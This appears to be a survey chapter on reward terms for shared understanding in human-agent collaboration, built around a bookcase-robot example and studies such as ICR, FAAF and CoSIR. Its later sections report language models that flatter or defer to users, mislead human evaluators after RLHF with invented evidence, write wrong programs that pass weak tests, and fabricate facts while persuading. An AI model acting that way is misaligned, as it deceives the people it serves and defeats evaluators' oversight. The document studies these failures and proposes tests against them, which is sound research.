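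The loss may also come from ending the episode too soon. Suppose the robot will put up several shelves at the same height, with no feedback in between. Asking once loses 1 point, while relying on its guess loses an average of half a point per shelf. The two policies score the same for two shelves, and asking scores better for three or more, even without a bonus.

A bonus makes more sense when the designer values the understanding itself or can't list the outcomes that depend on it. Setting λ = 2 then means the designer would give up as much as 2 points of task return for one bit. Describing theweight as a trade-off makes it easier to discuss with the people affected. Ana would have no opinion about a weight of 2, but she could say whether she would accept a few minutes' delay to learn what the bracket does.

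### Why CoSIR falls outside the guarantee

CoSIR measures a message's value by how much it lowers team surprisal. With negative team surprisal as the potential, this value has exactly the potential-based form with γ = 1. However, we infer from the method's formulas, not from experiments, that its full reward does not preserve the best policy.

One reason is that Chen and colleagues remove the negative values of true, well-founded statements, so losses no longer offset gains. Suppose a true rating makes the right option look worse and raises team surprisal by 1 bit, and another rating then lowers it by 3. The team has gained 2 bits, but the information values add up to 3. The removal does serve a good purpose, because penalizing agents for the discouraging rating could teach them to hide it.

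The total also depends on how much agents say, because each statement carries a penalty of 0.01. Questions add to the total because an agent can earn up to 2 points for a question worth two bits, and the teammate who answers can earn about 1.4 for supplying them.

The guarantee wouldn't apply even without these adjustments, because CoSIR gives no reward for the team's final result, and Bahrpeyma limits the guarantee to terms that designers add to a task reward. CoSIR also credits each statement separately, whereas the potentials cancel only if the algorithm adds up the rewards over the episode.

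Chen and colleagues have little reason to want the guarantee, because a final potential of 0 would give well-informed and ignorant teams the same total added reward. The case for CoSIR has to depend on how its agents perform in other tasks.

### Credit for what the person would have done anyway

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* that an added term can make an agent worse at its task. They studied *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and asked 30 experienced players about their goals in a game. More players chose a high personal performance score than chose winning. Other popular goals were taking part in team fights, defeating several opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources.

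The researchers started with an agent trained to win and trained it further on a weighted sum of two returns:

J = task return + α × the person's return on their own goals

The weight α plays the same role as λ, although the person's goals are more about enjoyment than understanding. A program that imitates strong human players stood in for the person.

Adding the person's reward directly helped the simulated person achieve these goals, but the team won far less often. The agent followed its partner around for the whole game. Gao and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. A good player will defeat some opponents without help, and if the agent is nearby at the time, the algorithm credits it for being there.

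Their remedy is to estimate how well the person would do with the original agent and subtract that:

human gain = the person's return with the new agent − their expected return with the original agent

Training then favours actions with a larger gain than the average positive gain. In Ana's case, the robot would get credit only for what she learns beyond what she would have known anyway. Gao and colleagues also had the agent play half of its training games in teams without the simulated person, to maintain its skill.

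It is less clear why the subtraction helped. The direct method also subtracts an estimate of what the person would normally achieve, but with the current agent instead of the original one. Neither estimate depends on the agent's next action, so in the standard theory of such algorithms, subtracting it affects how noisy learning is but not its average direction. Judging by the printed formulas, both methods therefore optimize the same objective. The improvement may come from steadier learning, or from a filter the paper mentions that discards actions with no gain. Either way, a bad result at one weight can come from poor credit assignment rather than from the weight itself.

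Each of the 30 players then played 20 games, some teamed with the original agent and others with the human-gain agent, without knowing which was which. Half of the players ranked in the top 1 per cent and the others in the top 30 per cent.

| | Top 1%: original agent | Top 1%: human-gain agent | Top 30%: original agent | Top 30%: human-gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
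| Performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

If the players split their games evenly between the agents, the human-gain agent's teams won 14 fewer games out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. But its win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each agent played 10,000 games, so the drop is probably real.

The players' ratings suggest that they found the trade-off worthwhile, although the stakes were low. They earned $5 per game plus $2 for winning, so a five-percentage-point drop in the win rate cost them about ten cents a game. They might have judged the trade-off differently in a tournament.

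### What happens as the weight rises

If training always found the best policy for its reward, raising the weight λ would never increase the task return, because the agent trained at λ = 0 would already have the highest possible task return. Raising λ would also never reduce the quantity that the added term measures. If either happens in an experiment, training missed the best policy at one of the weights, or the difference is due to chance.

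Four studies varied the weight of an added term:

| Study and partner | Task result as the weight rose | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, simulated person | Fewer wins, with a large drop at high weights | The person's goals improved, but their performance score suffered at high weights |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues, follower agent | Best at 0.01, much worse at 0.1 | The follower predicted the exit more accurately |
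| Persiani and Hellström, observing program | Completed tunnels fell from 99% to 87% | The true policy became easier to identify |
| Li, Wu and Meng, simulated user | Answer score of 0.736 with no bonus, about 0.70 at 0.1, 0.795 at 0.3 and about 0.70 at 0.5 | The agent asked far more often at 0.3 than with no bonus |

In the maze and the financial questions, the task result was best when the added term had a weight above zero, which suggests that the term helped the agents learn. The evidence from the financial questions is weaker because it comes from single training runs. In the tunnels, the term only made the task result worse. The researchers in that experiment adjusted policies that were already trained, so the term could not speed up learning.

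Gao and colleagues' results show that putting too much weight on the added term can also harm the person's own goals. A player on a losing team has fewer chances to perform well. Similarly, if the robot explained so much that the bookcase was never finished, Ana wouldn't get to see how the bracket holds it up.

Gao and colleagues also tried having the agent help the person only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold, and otherwise focus on winning. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins and less help with the person's goals. Under a similar rule, the bookcase robot could give explanations while the work is on schedule but would postpone them when a board is about to fall.

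A weight may also have less influence than it seems to. In *COSAC* (2026), several agents answer multiple-choice questions, and a weight balances rewards for individual accuracy and agreement on the right answer. The accuracy reward is the share of agents who are right. The agreement reward is the share who chose the most common answer, or 0 if that answer is wrong. The two rewards are equal when the most common answer is right, so the weight affects the total reward only when that answer is wrong. For example, if two agents out of five are right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the accuracy reward is 0.4 and the agreement reward is 0. Changing the weight therefore can't show how much accuracy a team would give up for agreement.

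None of these experiments measures the trade-off between task success and a person's understanding, so a designer who cares about Ana's understanding has to measure it directly.

### A procedure for setting λ

1. **Set the acceptable loss.** Before training, the designer should decide whether the term is a learning aid or a change of goal, and how much task return they would give up. For a learning aid, the answer is none.
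2. **Train at λ = 0.** Several random seeds show how much the results vary by chance. Besides a run of the same length as the others, a longer one shows whether the agent would eventually have caught up without the added term.
3. **Sweep λ.** A rough estimate of where the best policy changes is the task return lost divided by the understanding gained, as with 0.5 / 0.286 in the shelf example. The designer can try values well below and above it, such as 0.2, 0.6, 1.8, 5 and 15, with several seeds each.
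4. **Plot both measures.** One axis should show task return without the added term. The other should show new partners' scores on one of the tests of understanding described earlier.
5. **Remove one term at a time.** At the chosen weight, the designer should retrain the agent without each added term in turn, keeping everything else the same. If removing a term changes neither measure, the agent doesn't need it.

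Suppose the sweep for Ana's robot includes these results, where the quiz score is the share of questions about the bookcase that new owners answer correctly:

| λ | Task return | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 9.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.8 | 8.8 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.70 |

If the differences are larger than the variation between seeds, the designer can rule out λ = 0, which does worse than 0.6 on both measures, and λ = 15, which does worse than 1.8 on both. In that case, the rise in task return from 9.0 to 9.1 means that the added term also helped the robot learn the task. The choice between 0.6 and 1.8 depends on whether raising the quiz score by 0.20 is worth losing 0.3 points of task return. The drop in the quiz score at λ = 15 suggests that training has become unstable or that the robot is earning the added reward without teaching people much.

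A constraint can be easier to set than a weight. At odds of 95/5, a fixed λ makes the robot ask either always or never, except exactly at the threshold. If the designer instead requires the robot to resolve at least half of its uncertainty on average, it can ask half of the time, for an average task return of 9.25. When the odds vary between shelves, the robot can meet the requirement by asking where it loses the least task return per bit of information. At 92/8, asking lowers the expected return by 0.2 points and resolves about 0.40 bits, a loss of 0.5 points per bit, compared with 1.75 at 95/5.

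The designer can also train the robot to maximise understanding while keeping its task return above, say, 8.7. This suits a designer who knows how much delay Ana will tolerate but can't say how much a gain in understanding is worth.

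## When the reward produces agreement without understanding

When the added reward had its highest weight, Ana's robot may have earned it without teaching people much. Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point whenever it and Ana give the same answer about what the bracket is for. Ana thinks the bracket is a spare part. If the robot explains the bracket's real purpose, she accepts the explanation 80 per cent of the time. The robot could also tell her she is right.

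| Average added reward | Explain | Agree with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if the answers match | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 point if both answers are right | 0.8 | 0 |

A reward for matching answers therefore trains the robot to agree with her.

### Four routes to false agreement

The robot can also raise a measure of agreement without deferring to Ana. They may both accept the same error, such as a misprint in the booklet. The robot may persuade her of something false. Or she may feel informed and say she understands, although she couldn't explain what the bracket does.

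| What happened | What the logs would show | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept an error | Early agreement, with nobody checking the booklet or the wall | Compare both partners' answers with the facts |
| The agent defers | The agent changes its answer after an objection that contains no new evidence | Replay the conversation with the person's opinion removed or reversed |
| The agent persuades | Only the person changes position, after repeated pressure or claims with no source | Check each claim, and see whether people resist the agent when it argues for something false |
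| The person feels informed | Thanks, high ratings and "got it", but no restatement in the person's own words | Ask questions later, or set a new job without the agent |

It can be unclear from the logs alone whether a robot that changes its answer after Ana objects has deferred to her or learned from her. Suppose the robot calls the bracket a safety part 90 per cent of the time when she gives no opinion, and 30 per cent of the time when she calls it a spare. Her opinion has lowered the rate by 60 percentage points without adding any evidence, so the robot is deferring.

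Testing for persuasion needs a different comparison, because a change in Ana's belief can be a sign of good teaching. The researcher can have the agent argue for both true and false claims. If people's average confidence rises from 50 to 80 per cent for the true claims and from 50 to 75 per cent for the false ones, the agent is good at convincing people but has hardly helped them tell true from false.

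Shared errors are especially hard to notice when the partners are copies of one language model, because they probably have the same gaps in their knowledge. Adding more copies could then produce a larger majority for the same mistake.

### ICR: task reward and a penalty for being easily led

In preliminary experiments, Nath and Krishnaswamy found that rewarding agents for consensus was counterproductive and often made their answers less correct. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their method, the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR, October 2025), combines task reward with the two penalties described earlier:

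maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ U_task ] − λ_H KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_intent KL(π ‖ π_CF)

Here π_ref imitates conversations generated by GPT-4o, and π_CF is the agent's own policy when its prompt includes a notice that the partner's suggestion will "definitely not improve your performance".

The main example is the Wason card task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s. A group sees four cards, U, S, 8 and 9, and must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U, which might have an odd number on the back, and 9, which might have a vowel. Turning over 8 is useless because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. Suppose the agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. If the agent gives in, the two will agree on a wrong answer. ICR is meant to produce an agent that thinks the rule through and chooses U and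 9.

The penalty applies equally to good and bad suggestions. Suppose the partner suggests 9, choosing it is worth 1 point, and the agent would choose it only 10 per cent of the time after reading the notice. If that 10 per cent stays fixed, the objective is highest when the agent follows the suggestion nearly always at a λ_intent of 0.01, 94 per cent of the time at 0.2, and only 23 per cent of the time at 1.0. The agent can avoid this conflict between reward and penalty by learning why 9 matters, because it will then choose 9 with or without the notice.

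Nath and Krishnaswamy compared these three weights over 8,000 training steps, with three random seeds each, in a version of the card task without free conversation. A weight of 0.2 gave the best training reward. At 0.01, agents were worse at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 they put consistency ahead of the task. The comparison tracked only training reward, so it does not show how the weight affected common ground.

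### What the theorems establish

The paper also proves that an agent trained by standard methods generally falls short of the best possible collaborator, unless its partner's suggestions have trivial influence or the reward already captures that influence. The proof compares an agent that accounts for its partner's future suggestions with one that doesn't. But an agent trained in live conversations with the same partner would encounter those suggestions and could learn from task reward how far to trust them, so the theorem doesn't show that task reward alone must fail in that case.

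Another theorem limits how far an ICR agent can fall short:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ [2γR_max / (1 − γ)²] × (ε + CΔ)

Here π* is the best policy, R_max is the largest one-step reward, ε is the error in learning the task, and C measures how strongly suggestions affect the best behaviour. Δ is the average divergence that ICR penalises. At γ = 0.99, the part in square brackets is 19,800 times R_max. If rewards are never negative, the return cannot exceed 100 times R_max, so the limit is informative only when ε + CΔ is below about 0.005.

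The proof also assumes that the best collaborator would answer in much the same way after reading the notice. This assumption is least realistic when the partner has something useful to say. The theorem suggests using a very large λ_intent, which makes Δ vanish, but in the experiment a weight of 1.0 was already too high. The case for ICR therefore depends on its experimental results rather than on the proof.

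### ICR's results and its measures

Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, and tested it in 100 conversations on the card task and 100 on the Weights Task, in which a group uses a balance scale to work out how much coloured blocks weigh. GPT-4o made a suggestion at each of 15 turns. The table compares ICR with PPO, imitation of GPT-4o, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

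| Training | Weights Task score | Card accuracy | Card "common ground" gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

ICR also performed best when agents could only express fixed choices instead of talking freely. It scored 10.87 on the Weights Task, compared with 7.81 for PPO and 7.60 for DPO. Its accuracy on the card task was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for PPO and 0.79 for DPO.

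Smaller tests with 50 conversations help explain the gain. The ICR agents scored only 7.23 on the Weights Task when the researchers hid GPT-4o's suggestions from them, so the agents had not simply learned to ignore their partner. Ordinary PPO training with the notice added to half of the prompts, but without the penalty, produced a score of 8.34, which suggests that the penalty matters more than exposure to the notice.

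The common ground measure in the card task is badly named. It counts the types of solution that come up during a conversation and subtracts the number proposed at the start. A group that discusses three new wrong answers and never agrees scores 3, and a group that starts with the right answer and understands it scores 0. The definition also doesn't fit the results. A count over the whole conversation can't be lower than the count at the start, yet the imitation agents averaged −0.13.

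The Weights Task score is more relevant, but it multiplies the number of statements a group agrees on by the share that are correct. A group that agrees on 20 statements, 12 of them correct, scores 12. A group that agrees on 11 statements, all correct, scores 11, even though its members could rely on everything they agreed on.

All the suggestions in the main tests came from a fixed model, GPT-4o, which had also played both sides in the training conversations. When an untrained Llama 3 8B made the suggestions instead, the ICR agents scored 8.45, much closer to their score with no suggestions than to their score with GPT-4o. The researchers did not test PPO or DPO with this weaker partner, so the result doesn't show whether ICR handles poor advice better than they do. No people took part in the conversations. The published results also don't include an agent trained with a reward for common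 ground, so they don't directly compare ICR with adding such a reward.

### When a larger common ground contains more errors

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) distinguishes how much a group agrees from how accurate that agreement is. The researchers trained agents to interrupt a group and prompt it to reconsider its assumptions without giving the answer. The group members were copies of GPT-4o-mini. For each task, each kind of agent took part in 50 ten-turn conversations.

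The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF) trains an agent on pairs of interruptions, one of which GPT-4o rated better than the other. The agent learns to favour the better interruption both with and without a description of the group's disagreement. Training both ways is meant to teach it to recognise important disagreements as well as respond to them.

The researchers repeated the tests with group members whose instructions were to acknowledge each interruption but not act on it. These are the results for the Weights Task:

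| Group and agent | Statements agreed at the end | Average share that were wrong | Size adjusted for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group, DPO | 5.71 | 16.6% | 4.91 |
| Ordinary group, FAAF | 5.14 | 7.1% | 4.58 |
| Resistant group, DPO | 5.76 | 8.4% | 5.33 |
| Resistant group, FAAF | 8.30 | 7.8% | 7.82 |

In ordinary groups, DPO led to slightly more agreement than FAAF, but about one in six of the statements its groups agreed on was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for FAAF. DPO still has the higher adjusted score. Whether its groups did better depends on how much harm a false belief can do, which the adjusted score does not measure. One wrong belief about the bracket could matter more than several correct beliefs about screws.

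FAAF also did better in the card task, where ordinary groups found the exact solution 48.5 per cent of the time with FAAF and 41.8 per cent with DPO. But group members changed their minds about equally often with both agents, in 27.0 per cent of opportunities with FAAF and 26.4 per cent with DPO. PPO produced the most changes, at 32.2 per cent, but the smallest improvement over members' initial answers. A prompt to reconsider is useful only if it leads people to better answers, which the number of changed minds doesn't measure.

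Oddly, groups told to resist the FAAF agent agreed on more statements than ordinary groups did. Nath and colleagues suggest that members of these groups kept restating the same claims until they settled on them. GPT-4o extracted the agreed statements from the conversations, so the higher count may partly reflect this repetition.

### Training on approval

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the agent to give answers that this model scores highly. If people approve of a false but convincing answer, RLHF can reinforce it.

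*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence from human evaluators. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved a larger share of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely rose.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
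|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence for them. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so the students relied more on small tests of their own. One program passed four of these tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set.

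A later audit considerably weakens this evidence. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach little except how to sound right.

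Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with general user preferences, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt also made a difference. They did not rerun the other two experiments or the human study. The original researchers told them that the information was deliberately limited because human judges often lack the full context.

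The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the result is better read as a warning about poorly informed judges than as an estimate of RLHF's usual effect. The same problem could arise with Ana's robot if the robot had lost the page about the bracket and its judge had never seen that page.

Rewarding agents for approval can also favour those that defer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data in which evaluators were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

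Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such deference more common. In their idealised model, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward r:

π(reply) ∝ π_base(reply) × exp(βr)

β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 points higher than correction. At β = 5, the trained model will agree 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 10, 88 per cent. If correction scored higher, the same training would reduce false agreement. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief beforehand would change very little at moderate β.

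Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty on agreement that stops false agreement from becoming more common, which is 0.2 points in this example. The penalty returns the rate of false agreement to 50 per cent rather than zero because it removes only the increase caused by training. The designer must also know which beliefs are false, or the robot would lose reward for agreeing with Ana when she is right. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common and changed models' behaviour in every set-up tested.

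### Changing the person to suit the agent

An agent can also raise agreement by changing what the other person thinks. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. This skill would help the robot correct Ana's mistake about the bracket, but it could also help the robot pass on its own mistakes.

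In about 91,000 conversations between people and 17 models on 707 political issues, more persuasive models tended to be less accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The models' claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 19 per cent were mostly inaccurate. Training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, although in some cases the loss was only about two points. Most of the claims were reasonably accurate, so persuasion does not require falsehood, but a reward for persuasion alone does not discourage falsehood either.

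*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) tests such a reward with simulated listeners. Training raised the average change in a stubborn listener's belief from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.86 for another. The models also invented more facts and used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief". After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. Making a simulated partner harder to persuade, as mentalized self-play does, can make the problem worse if the reward doesn't depend on the truth.

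A designer can check facts about the bracket against a booklet, but not Ana's goals, because those depend on her. Suppose she wants a low shelf, which takes extra work that subtracts 2 points from the robot's reward. The robot earns 10 points for building the shelf at the height she wants and 3 more if they agree about the height. If the program uses what she wants at the end, the robot earns 11 points for building the low shelf and 13 for persuading her to want a high one and building that. If the program uses what she wanted at the start, persuading her earns only the 3 points for agreement.

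Fixing the goal at the start has a drawback, because Ana may have a good reason to change her mind. For example, a low shelf might block a socket she had forgotten. The designer could take other people who want a low shelf, give them the robot's facts from a neutral source, and see how many switch. If 20 per cent switch after reading about the socket and 70 per cent switch after talking to the robot, most of the robot's influence comes from something other than the facts.

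### How far the safeguards work

A designer can address these problems by making the added reward depend on accuracy, keeping the evaluator fixed, and testing people's understanding later. The evidence is strongest for the first measure. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, and had people judge the results on 160 questions. Correctness improved, and wrong answers that people accepted increased much less than they did after training on approval.

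That experiment also shows the limit of rewarding only correct answers. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure". They were misled less often, but they had not necessarily learned why the right answer was right. If the robot earned reward whenever Ana reached the right belief, it could still invent an accident report to convince her that the bracket matters. The condition therefore has to cover the agent's claims as well as the conclusion. CoSIR does this by penalising invented facts, but only in tasks where a program has access to every fact.

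Freezing the evaluator improved CIGAsk's answers. This is evidence that freezing makes training steadier, but it doesn't show that a frozen evaluator resists manipulation, because an agent can learn a fixed evaluator's weaknesses too. In the programming experiment, the reward always came from the same two easy tests, and the agent learned to write wrong programs that passed similar tests. A designer can check for this by scoring the agent with an evaluator not used in training.

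If the evaluator is a simulated person, its beliefs also have to change as people's do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated people with records of how real people's beliefs changed during conversations. Language models given ordinary prompts scored 64 for human-likeness, a simulator that tracked its beliefs explicitly with a Bayesian network scored 81, and a human reference scored 80. The Bayesian simulator is therefore a better candidate for training, though matching how people's beliefs change doesn't show that it would remember or misunderstand an explanation as a person would.

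Delayed comprehension tests come closest to measuring what the designer wants to know, because Ana has to answer without the robot's help. In the study of computer science students, questions after the work showed that the coding agent left students understanding their code less, even though they preferred it. The students answered soon after finishing, so the study did not test what they would remember a year later.

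Using such tests as a training reward would be slow and expensive. Giving a ten-minute quiz after each of a thousand conversations would take about 167 hours of people's time. The robot might also learn to teach only the answers on the quiz. A cheaper plan is to train with an accuracy condition and a simulated partner, then give new owners a delayed quiz with fresh questions. This quiz would show whether the training had worked, but it would not by itself teach the robot to explain better.
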